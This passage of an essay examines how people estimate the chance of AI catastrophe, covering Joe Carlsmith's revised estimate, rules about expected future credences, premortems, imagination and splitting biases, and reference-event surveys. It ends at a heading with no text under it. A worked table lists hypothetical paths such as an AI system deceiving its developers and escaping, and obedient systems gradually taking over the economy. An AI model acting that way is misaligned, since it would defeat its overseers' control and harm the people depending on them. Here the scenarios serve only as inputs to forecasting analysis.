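In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith describes imagining himself facing a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, then billions of these machines, then something more capable still. He expected to feel very scared, "More than 8% scared", rather than 92% confident that things would turn out fine, and concluded that his 5% estimate had been too low. By May 2022, thirteen months after making his report public, he had added a note putting his estimate above 10%.

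Carlsmith's estimate had changed, and so had the way he used his feelings. When he first heard about AI risk in 2013, he laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he found the arguments strong enough to take seriously, but they didn't frighten him. He could picture a nuclear war or an epidemic, but an AI takeover was an abstraction. He remembers looking at farmland from a bus and wondering if he was supposed to imagine it covered in computers. At the time he regarded his lack of fear as important evidence that his reasoning might have gone wrong, since his gut reaction was that life would go on as normal.

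He still thinks that when people's feelings and actions don't match what they say they believe, they should question the mismatch. But he now gives less weight to his own gut scepticism about AI, partly because of how his gut has reacted in other cases. Young men going off to war may know that they will see friends die and still be unprepared for it. People know that they will die and still learn something when a doctor shows them the scan. In both cases, the lack of feeling beforehand was no evidence that the event wouldn't happen.

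Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, yet when he tried the new generation around the time of GPT-4, he had a strong sense that this was "actually" real. A research paper from the same period described 25 AI characters living in a simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. Reading it made him more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. He had learned little new, because a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that somebody would build such a thing. He concludes from these reactions that a person who reacts strongly to an event they expected probably had information that their gut feeling hadn't reflected.

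### How one person gets both 18% and 42%

Carlsmith gives a worked example of this, written before GPT-6 existed. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Before seeing the model, this person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it isn't scary smart and 20% if it is, reasoning that a very capable GPT-6 would leave less time to prepare. If they could use a scary smart GPT-6 today, their gut would react and they would say 50%.

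| | Chance | Risk as judged from a distance | Risk as judged up close |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 is "scary smart" | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-6 is not | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall risk | | 18% | 42% |

The overall risk is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is. It is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18% using the reaction from a distance, and 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% using the closer reaction. The person has the same beliefs about how good GPT-6 will be in both columns, so the whole 24-point difference comes from consulting their gut while the model is still far away and they feel nothing about it.

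A bet shows why holding both views is a mistake. Suppose the person agrees now that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 after a catastrophe. They expect to value the ticket at $20 by then, so $30 looks like a good price. When GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, they put the risk at 50%, value the ticket at $50, and have to sell it for $30. Nobody could collect on this ticket, but the person would make the same mistake with any decision that depends on the same probability, such as how much safety research to do beforehand.

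The arithmetic shows that 18% today and 50% on meeting the model are inconsistent, but not which estimate to change. The person could raise today's estimate to 42%, or keep 18% and plan to distrust the fright they would feel when they meet the model.

### How much more worried a person can expect to become

The example follows a general rule that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, each weighted by its probability. In the 42% case, the person has an 80% chance of soon being at 50% and a 20% chance of being at 10%, which averages to 42%. The rule applies to any evidence, because someone who will think the risk is higher whatever they learn has no reason to wait before raising their estimate.

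This limits how likely a large increase can be. Suppose someone puts AI catastrophe at 1% but thinks there is a 20% chance that they will later put it at 10%. Those cases alone contribute 0.2 × 10% = 2% to the average, which is more than 1%, and the remaining cases can't bring it back down because no credence is below zero. In general, if *q* is the chance that a credence *p* will grow at least *x*-fold, then *q* × *xp* can't exceed *p*, so *q* can't exceed 1/*x*. This is Markov's inequality. A person at 1% should therefore see at most a 50% chance of later being at 2% or more, and at most a 10% chance of being at 10% or more.

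The limit applies to ever reaching the higher figure, not just to being there on a given date. If the person stopped updating the moment they first reached 10%, their credence would still have to average 1%, so the same calculation applies.

For many people the limit is below 1/*x*, because a chance of exactly 1/*x* requires the credence to fall to zero whenever it doesn't rise. Someone at 10% who can't imagine dropping below 5% in the next few years should put the chance of reaching 20% at no more than one in three, since (10 − 5) ÷ (20 − 5) = 1/3.

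The rule constrains extreme estimates the most. David Thorstad's estimate in response to Carlsmith's argument is 0.00002%, or one in five million. To hold that figure consistently, a person must think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. If they also thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be as impressive as it turned out to be, seeing it could at most double their estimate, to 0.00004%. Thorstad has since called his figure too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense, so he may not accept that the rule is relevant.

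Carlsmith uses the rule against people who say they are waiting for a particular kind of evidence. Someone might put the risk below 1 in 1,000 until a leading journal publishes the argument. If they think there is a 10% chance of publication, and publication would raise their estimate above 1%, then their estimate should already be above 0.1 × 1%, which is 1 in 1,000. The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

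Carlsmith doesn't want people to apply the rule mechanically, and he illustrates why with a man asked how likely it is that the next president will be a potato. The man says 1 in 10^50, and a second later changes it to 1 in 10^40. By the rule, he should have been almost certain that he would never make such a change. But the change isn't foolish, because his first answer just meant "very unlikely" and he hadn't considered what he might think later. Many numbers for AI risk are probably similar. When one of them grows a hundredfold, it is more useful to conclude that the old figure was wrong than to hold the new one down for consistency. Carlsmith's own estimate doubled from 5%. By the rule, that had less than a 50% chance of happening, so the change isn't very strange, and he thinks new evidence may explain some of it. He also allows that he was simply wrong in 2021 and should say "oops".

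### Increases that a person can see coming

The rule constrains only the average change in your confidence, so you can still predict which way it will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to read the result, has a 99% chance of becoming more confident. The 1% chance of falling from 99% to zero balances the 99% chance of rising by one percentage point.

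People should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already think is true, so someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to worry less as evidence arrives over the years. Carlsmith regrets not asking himself in 2021 whether he expected this. His 5% estimate implied that he would probably become calmer, but he suspects that he secretly expected the opposite. Anyone can add this question to the surprise check, since people may find it easier to say whether they expect to be more worried in five years than to say how surprised they would be by the end of the world.

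There is a legitimate exception, which Carlsmith got from the researcher Katja Grace. A person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. They therefore have an 80% chance of passing that point without seeing a sign, and would then raise their estimate of the risk to 10%. They can predict this increase but shouldn't make it now, because there is also a 20% chance that they will see the sign and lower their estimate to zero.

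Many moderate views about AI imply that worry should rise before it falls. Someone may think that very capable AI will probably arrive in the coming decades and will probably turn out safe. Each year of rapid progress makes its arrival more likely, so this person should expect to grow more worried for a while and to relax only after the dangerous period has passed. This holds only if they can't learn in advance how dangerous the AI will be. If earlier systems give good evidence about whether later ones will be controllable, this person should start to feel reassured or alarmed sooner.

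The exception is small by Carlsmith's own figures. If he had been certain that the dangerous systems would be feasible by 2070, his 5% would have risen only to 7.7%, or somewhat higher if they arrived early. A rise above 10% would mostly require changing his mind about the later premises, such as how hard it is to make these systems safe. Similarly, a boater who passes the place for the sign and suddenly feels a 50% chance of death needs a reason to think that the waterfall is big.

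### Whether the closer reaction deserves more trust

The argument for moving from 18% to 42%, or from 5% to above 10%, depends on believing that the fear a person would feel up close is based on better information than their present calm. Carlsmith generally believes this about himself, because forecasting is difficult and "future Joe has a lot more data". He also thinks that fully understanding some words, such as "superintelligence", takes first-hand experience. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count for a battle, but Carlsmith would trust a soldier who was there to know what a casualty means.

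Carlsmith raises an obvious counterexample, fear of flying. A nervous passenger may know that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on board. They shouldn't raise their estimate today, because the rule about average future credences only holds for someone who expects to respond sensibly to evidence. A fear of AI could be like this, and Carlsmith accepts that deciding whether it is takes judgement.

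Being close to an event can also dull people's reaction to it. People get used to things quickly, and machines that once seemed frightening, such as ones that beat people at chess, became part of ordinary life. Carlsmith imagines someone watching an AI system do exactly what they used to dread, and thinking that it can't be the scary thing because "I still have back pain". He doesn't dismiss this calm as an error. If people should worry more now because they expect to be frightened later, they should also worry less now if they expect to be reassured. He hopes that his own future reaction will be relief.

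A reader who commented on the essay objected that nobody can consult their future gut. The reader argued that people doing the exercise are reasoning from what they know now, and that imagining a future reaction only obscures this. The reader is right that the exercise provides no information from the future, but it can still bring out present knowledge that a calculation left unused, as Carlsmith thinks it did for him. However, gut reactions can be wrong, and the exercise adds a second source of error because people can also mispredict their reactions.

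One way to tell fright from insight is to ask what the person would have learned by the time they felt it. The nervous passenger learns nothing about the aircraft by boarding it. Someone who meets a machine that plans better than they do learns how capable it is, but Carlsmith had already assumed that capability when he arrived at 92%. His estimate depended on whether such a machine would seek power and whether people could stop it, and a first encounter might teach them little about either. A defender could reply that people assume the capability without grasping what it means, and a real encounter would make them see how much depends on controlling it. This seems plausible for someone who has only thought about AI in the abstract, but it gives a specialist who has worked with the systems for years less reason to raise their estimate.

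### What has happened since GPT-6 arrived

OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so the example is no longer hypothetical. A good test would have asked people before the release how capable they expected the model to be and how likely they thought catastrophe was, then asked them about catastrophe again afterwards. If those who had correctly predicted the model's abilities still raised their estimates of catastrophe sharply, Carlsmith's diagnosis would look right. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

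The existing evidence is much weaker. Carlsmith's estimate was still "double-digit" in late 2025, when he announced his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. That agrees with his 2022 note, but it covers everything from 10% to 99% and came before GPT-6. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he "now sees" a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The word "now" suggests that he has become more worried, but he is one person, and people who become alarmed attract more coverage. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development, but someone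 could hold that view on policy with a risk estimate of 2% or 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures from its 2022 tournament and its 2026 panel can't fill the gap either, because they describe different events. Even a clean before-and-after survey would be hard to interpret, because everyone on a panel sees the same new model. If they all raised their estimates at once, they might have been badly calibrated, or the world might have turned out worse than they had reasonably expected. It would take many model releases to tell the two apart.

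One person can collect this evidence for themselves. Before the next major model comes out, they can write down what they expect it to do, their current risk estimate, and the estimate they expect to hold after using it. If the model does roughly what they predicted and their worry still jumps, their earlier reaction was too calm in that case. If they get used to the model within a week, they have learned something about how much to trust the fear they imagined.

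## Running a premortem on the estimate, in both directions

The surprise check produces only a single rating, so a person whose rating clashes with their estimate may not know why. A premortem gives them written reasons that they can compare with the calculation one by one. Gary Klein, Kahneman's co-author on expert intuition, developed it for project teams as the opposite of a postmortem. Before the outcome is known, the team imagines that the project has failed and explains why.

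Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) describes the steps. Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, instead of asking what might go wrong as in an ordinary review. For the next few minutes everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet for fear of giving offence. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

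One of Klein's examples is a project to build software for planning military air campaigns. In the premortem, a man who had been silent through the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. Members of the team already knew both things, and the premortem made it acceptable to say them.

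A forecaster working alone may gain less from a premortem, because there are no quiet colleagues whose doubts it could bring out. But forecasters also have reasons they would rather not write down. A safety researcher may not want to write that the problem turned out to be easy, or an employee of an AI company that the company's own model caused the disaster. Carlsmith suspected that his friends' worries had influenced his judgement, and a private list of reasons is an easy way to look for such pressure.

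### Two histories instead of one

Project managers run premortems on failure because they want to prevent it. A forecaster is checking an estimate that could be too high or too low, so they need to imagine both outcomes. If the estimate is a 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2070, the forecaster first assumes that it is 2071 and the catastrophe has happened, and writes down how. Then, separately, they assume that it hasn't happened, and write down why.

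The safe account needs causes as specific as those in the disaster account, so "nothing went wrong" is not enough. Perhaps the dangerous systems stayed too expensive to build, or an early accident frightened governments into strict controls. The disaster account also needs a better explanation than bad luck. Someone who gave catastrophe a 5% chance can always say that 1-in-20 events sometimes happen, but that doesn't help them find what their calculation left out.

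The forecaster then looks for each reason in the calculation. In Carlsmith's argument, the second and fourth premises, on incentives and deployment, already cover a history in which a company releases a power-seeking system because its rivals are about to. That history is no reason to change the estimate unless the forecaster forgot about rivals when choosing those numbers. But the calculation omits a history in which many obedient systems gradually take over economic decisions until people can no longer take them back. It fits none of the six premises because no system in it seeks power.

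The number of reasons on a premortem's list is not evidence of how likely failure is, because any complicated undertaking can fail in many ways, whether its chance of failure is 2% or 80%. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports that ten video game teams, running premortems early in a year-long project, found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. The reasons also describe what a catastrophe would look like if one occurred. For example, a war between great powers might appear in half of all plausible disaster histories even if the chance of disaster were only 1%.

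People don't always act on the reasons they find. Many of the game teams' reasons were about overly complex designs, yet surprisingly few teams simplified theirs. A forecaster can make the same mistake by writing a good list of reasons but not revising the old premises.

### What the experiments measured

Klein's article cites only one study as evidence for the method, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event had already happened raised people's "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The behavioural economist Jason Collins points out in *The premortem* that the increase was in the number of reasons. People who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who treated it as possible. The researchers didn't assess the quality of those reasons, so the extra ones may not have been any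 good.

Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They asked 178 university students, under five experimental conditions, to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. After the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A forecaster of AI catastrophe gets only the drop in confidence, because the exercise doesn't fix any of the problems it identifies.

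Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, added the opposite exercise, the promortem. In their study, 53 students read a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach, which gave everyone five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed in confidence from those who did the unrelated task. Perhaps people reading a plan already picture it working, so imagining success adds little. If so, someone who expects AI to turn out well will be moved more by the disaster history, and someone who expects doom will be moved more by the safe one.

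The same researchers found no reliable difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did one in groups. This is mildly reassuring for a forecaster working alone, although 43 students are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The best evidence that premortems uncover real omissions comes from *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop and colleagues, 2016), which compared the method with brainstorming. In the experiment, as Collins describes it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which method a team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams produced more risks that scored above 70 on both scales.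 The plan was based on a real project, and the panel found that the premortem teams were also better at identifying the disastrous surprises that its original planners had missed.

This is much closer to what a forecaster needs, because the panel compared the lists with something that had actually happened. But the teams didn't estimate how likely the torpedo project was to fail, so the experiment tested only their ability to find overlooked risks, which is a separate skill from giving those risks the right probabilities.

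*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good result. However, people who imagined failure blamed things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as research or updating a prediction. Similarly, a forecaster might write a history in which the calculation was sound and unforeseeable events made the estimate wrong.

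Most of these studies measured confidence, and lowering confidence helps only if it was too high. With projects it usually is, as CFAR's thesis-writing students found. No comparable record shows whether estimates of AI risk are usually too low or too high. Someone who starts at 0.1% and someone who starts at 90% could both write a gripping disaster history and become more worried, and at least one of them would be moving away from the truth.

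### How explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

A premortem's opening instruction closely resembles one that psychologists have used to distort people's judgements. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues had people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Although the participants knew that the event was hypothetical, those who had explained it thought it more likely that the patient would do it. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews this and later work, and reports the same bias in judgements about elections, sport and people's own performance. In one experiment, people were still more confident a week later in a theory they had been asked to explain.

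Imagining an event may make it seem more likely, even if people don't explain it. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but not a better record. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined event gave the same answers as those who only imagined it. Even the surprise check, which requires people to picture a catastrophe, could therefore raise their estimate.

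Derek Koehler's review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), offers a reason. To explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it could account for what they know. As they do, they look for evidence that fits it and neglect alternatives that would fit the evidence equally well. Koehler concludes that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. A premortem is such a task, because it starts by having people assume the failure has happened.

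Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) suspected that the problem also affected conditional predictions when nobody asked for an explanation. One of their examples is the likelihood that the price of oil will exceed $85 a barrel if Iran stops supplying it. Because the question states the outcome, people may search their memory for ways the condition could lead to it. Five of Carlsmith's six premises are conditional in this way, so people's estimates of them could include a little of this bias before any premortem begins.

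The risk grows if people repeatedly imagine the same frightening scene. In *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), 30 students imagined 90 possible events in their own lives, involving people, places and objects they knew. They imagined half the events four times on the day of the test and half once. Repetition made positive and negative events seem more plausible, but not neutral ones. Students whose plausibility ratings rose more also tended to report larger increases in arousal, with a correlation of 0.59. In a follow-up, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, the average plausibility rating was 2.93 for events imagined often and 2.60 for the rest.

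Carlsmith could read this result differently. After imagining the events once, the students found emotional events less plausible than neutral ones, and repetition only closed the gap. He thinks he was calm about AI early on because he failed to picture what he was talking about, and repeated imagining might correct that. The experiment can't show whether it did so for the students, because nobody checked which events later occurred. It does show that a researcher who has spent ten years picturing an AI takeover could find it more plausible than a newcomer does without having learned anything from the picturing.

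The effect doesn't always appear. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* (Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues, 2026), 187 students rated their chances of achieving nine personal goals. One group then imagined achieving each goal, three times for 15 seconds each. Immediately afterwards, their ratings were no higher than those of students who had searched for rotated letters instead, and about ten minutes later they were 0.31 points lower on a scale from 0 to 6. The students had chosen these goals and presumably thought about them often, which may have left less for imagination to change. If so, a disaster history should most influence people new to the subject.

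### Splitting an outcome into parts

A premortem produces several routes to the same outcome. Giving each route a probability and adding them up will usually produce a total that is too large. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Listing the parts of an outcome raises its judged probability, and listing the parts of the alternative lowers it.

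Doctors do this too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each judged the probability of only one outcome.

| Outcome for the patient | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
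| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The patient must have exactly one of these outcomes, so the total should be 100%. Each group of doctors gave too much weight to the outcome it was asked about and too little to the other three.

The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Of 149 medical students, half estimated the chance that the same man would survive his hospital stay and half the chance that he would die during it. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So asking about a disaster doesn't necessarily inflate its estimated probability. The inflation comes from comparing a specific possibility with an unspecified remainder, as people do when they weigh a detailed story of AI takeover against a vague hope that things will be fine.

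Splitting can also bring up possibilities that people had forgotten. In another of the experiments, 59 junior doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put the last at 50%. The other half were also given appendicitis and two other diseases, and their probabilities for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69%. Some of those doctors may have needed the reminder. But the heart patient's doctors also inflated their answers, and they couldn't have forgotten that people sometimes live for more than ten years.

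The splitting effect pushes estimates in the opposite direction to the problem that worried Soares and Yudkowsky. Dividing a disaster into steps that must all happen tends to lower the estimate, while dividing it into alternative routes, any of which would be enough, tends to raise it. A forecaster can therefore lower or raise the estimate just by choosing how to divide the disaster.

Philip Tetlock's study of expert political predictions included a scenario exercise of this kind, with forecasts that could be checked against real outcomes. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes a question about whether Canada would break up, asked around the time of Quebec's independence referendum. On the simple question, the experts' probabilities added up to 1. Tetlock then divided the possibilities into scenarios combining election results, referendum results, economic downturns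 and degrees of hostility, and the average total rose to 1.58. Among the "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, it reached 2.09.

Tetlock had the experts scale their answers back until the total was 1, but this didn't return the foxes to their original forecasts. The foxes had been more accurate than the "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and after branching and rescaling they were no better. Collins suggests that anyone recommending scenarios or premortems should consider the harm these exercises may do to some forecasters. The people most inclined to take every scenario seriously lost the most accuracy, and they are probably the most likely to enjoy the exercise.

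Scenarios don't always do harm. The forecasting project that identified the superforecasters trained some of its members to develop scenarios, and the training took less than an hour a year. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the project's training a rare case where teaching people to overcome their biases improved their decisions. The scenario course covered best and worst cases, but it also taught forecasters that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. They could then practise on scored questions.

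### Explaining the other outcome as well

Explaining a second outcome corrects the bias from explaining only one. Hirt and Markman tested this on 307 students, who read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter and saw each one's answers to a test of risk-taking. Each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the files showed no connection between risk-taking and success. Students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, why they might make worse ones, or why risk-taking might make no difference. Some explained two of these possibilities in turn. Everyone then rated the real relationship from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), with 7 meaning none.

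| What the students explained | Average rating | Average estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | 5.87 | −0.17 |
| Why it makes no difference | 8.10 | 0.29 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 10.12 | 0.65 |
| Two of the three, in any order | 8.24 to 8.93 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Giving one explanation reversed the students' view of the relationship, and giving a second returned them to the view held by students who explained nothing. The second explanation didn't have to be the exact opposite of the first. Hirt and Markman think that undoing one story shows people that the matter is less predictable than they had supposed, and that they then consider further possibilities unprompted. In a later experiment in the same paper, they found that the alternative has to seem plausible. A forecaster who writes a careful history of a disaster, and then a history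 of a safe outcome that they find implausible, will probably keep most of the bias.

The students who explained two possibilities were no closer to what the files showed, which was no relationship between boldness and performance. They had returned to the belief, which students apparently bring with them, that bold firefighters are better. A two-sided premortem may similarly cancel the distortion caused by imagining a disaster, but this is no reason to think the original 5% was right. If the distortion cancels completely, the estimate returns to 5%, and any benefit comes from finding reasons the calculation had left out.

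Other studies suggest the cancellation may not be complete. Craig Anderson, who ran the firefighter experiment in 1982, found that a second explanation greatly reduced the bias but left some preference for whichever relationship people had explained first. Hirt and Markman saw no effect of order. In case order matters, a forecaster who knows the disaster story best might write the safe history first. Anderson also had people describe both possible relationships before they saw any data, which worked just as well. This favours writing both histories before reading other people's scenarios.

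Writing two polished histories of the future could also leave a forecaster falsely satisfied that the subject is covered. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, gave people the case of a burger chain whose employees kept stealing food and asked them what was going on. Writing more than one explanation made people more willing to put off acting and look for information, but it could also make them feel that they had several good explanations and didn't need more data.

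For ordinary factual questions, listing reasons can give some of the same benefit as a premortem. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people write reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one and stating their confidence. Hirt and Markman count this among the techniques that have reduced overconfidence. It suits forecasters who get carried away by stories, because it doesn't involve telling one.

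### From 5% to 10%, and back to 8.3%

Suppose a forecaster using Carlsmith's premises estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. They write both histories, turn them into paths, and give each path a probability.

| Paths to catastrophe | Probability | Paths to safety | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system deceives its developers and escapes | 4% | Dangerous systems don't become feasible | 40% |
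| Rival companies release unsafe systems in a race | 3% | They do, and prove easy to control | 35% |
| Obedient systems gradually take over the economy | 2% | Control is hard, but researchers manage it | 20% |
| An army loses control of its AI systems | 1% | An accident leads governments to stop the work | 15% |
| Total | 10% | Total | 110% |

A forecaster who looked only at the left-hand side would conclude that their estimate should double. But the safe paths add up to 110%, which is impossible, and the two sides total 120%. Dividing each side by that total gives 10 ÷ 120 = 8.3% for catastrophe and 91.7% for safety.

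The rescaled figure is consistent, but it is higher than the forecaster's original 5%. The total for the catastrophe paths has doubled, while the total for the safe paths has grown only from 95% to 110%, about 16%. Rescaling would restore the original estimate only if both totals had grown by the same factor, which would require the safe paths to add up to 190%. The forecaster's odds of catastrophe have instead risen from 1:19 to 1:11.

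The exercise can easily inflate small probabilities more than large ones. A person who never writes a figure below 1% will give ten unlikely paths to catastrophe a total of at least 10%, whether their original estimate was 5% or 0.1%. In the latter case, the exercise would multiply the estimate a hundredfold. The result also depends on how they divide the safe side, even if they learn nothing new about AI. If they split the first safe path into two and gave each 25%, the safe total would rise to 120% and catastrophe would fall to 7.7%. If they instead combined the second and third safe paths and gave the combination 40%, the safe total would be 95% and catastrophe would be 9.5%.

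The paths on the left also overlap. Rival companies might release an unsafe system that then deceives its developers, so adding 4% to 3% counts that future twice and makes the total too high. The forecaster could assign each future to a single path, for instance according to which event made the catastrophe unavoidable, but they would have to decide on that rule before choosing any numbers.

It is safer to ignore the totals and use the new reasons to revise the original calculation. Three of the catastrophe paths involve systems that seek power, so Carlsmith's premises already cover them. They don't cover the gradual takeover by obedient systems. If the forecaster still gives that path 2% after comparing it with equally specific safe paths, that 2% is added to the 5%. On the safe side, they may realise that they didn't consider a frightening accident when they gave 40% to the fifth premise,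 that the problem grows until it disempowers humanity. Lowering that 40% to 30% cuts Carlsmith's product from 5.1% to 3.9%. Adding the 2% gives 5.9%, and another person could dispute either of the two named changes.

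## Comparing the estimate with familiar risks

A premortem can give a forecaster reasons to change 5% to 5.9%, but it doesn't help them grasp how large either probability is. A reference ladder, which is a list of familiar events, can help with that. The forecaster decides by feel whether AI catastrophe is more or less likely than each event, then checks whether the original estimate falls at the same point on the list.

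Suppose the estimate is a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. To the forecaster, the catastrophe feels less likely than rolling a five on a die (1 in 6) but more likely than an American dying in a car accident over a lifetime (about 1 in 100). That implies a probability between about 1% and 17%, which is consistent with the estimate. If the catastrophe had felt about as likely as tossing ten heads in a row (1 in 1,024), the implied probability would be about 50 times lower than the estimate. The surprise check could easily miss that kind of conflict.

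In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying by lightning is around 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that lightning rarely kills people these days and that allergies are probably a more common cause of death, and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000, so the comparison with lightning turned a guess at least 20 times too low into a good one.

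Rodriguez could use the lightning figure because she knew something about both ways of dying. Someone comparing lightning with an AI takeover has much less information. Karger thought reference events would probably improve forecasts on average, but said researchers didn't yet know whether they do.

### A 600,000-fold drop

The institute had already found that a ladder of reference events can strongly affect answers. Alongside its 2022 tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their probabilities of extinction as percentages. It then surveyed people from the same sample again, this time showing them ten reference events and asking them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The events included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

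| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage, no examples | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The first set of answers fell between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. The second set, taken literally, implies that extinction by AI this century is a third as likely as a given baby becoming president. Nothing about AI changed between the two surveys, and the respondents learned nothing about it.

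The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time. The format could matter because someone who thinks the risk is tiny and answers in whole percentages has to choose between 1% and zero, whereas "1 in X" lets them give a number in between. Errors near the bottom of a percentage scale also have more room to go up than down. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect and says it leads people to overstate low probabilities.

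According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people also generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone with a fixed sense of how dangerous AI is would therefore give a lower probability as "1 in X" than as a percentage, and the answers did move in that direction. But this effect is far too weak to explain the whole drop. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) tested formats on 5,520 people in Britain for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* and found mostly small differences. Their participants were reading probabilities, though, while the institute's respondents had to produce them.

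The examples probably had a large influence on the answers. A respondent who sees lightning and presidents on a list can infer that the researchers expect answers in that range. People who had already answered once might also have wondered whether the list was a hint that their first answer was too high. In a follow-up, the institute removed the lowest entries from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest one left. Karger thought they might have been badly calibrated, or might only have wanted to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, their answers show where AI extinction ranks among the examples, but the number depends on which examples were listed.

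Despite the change, the median for AI remained a similar share of the median for all causes, at 40% in the first survey and 50% in the second. These are ratios of medians, so they needn't match any one person's view, but they suggest that respondents had a fairly steady sense of how AI compares with other threats and hardly any sense of the absolute level of risk.

### Whether experts would move as far

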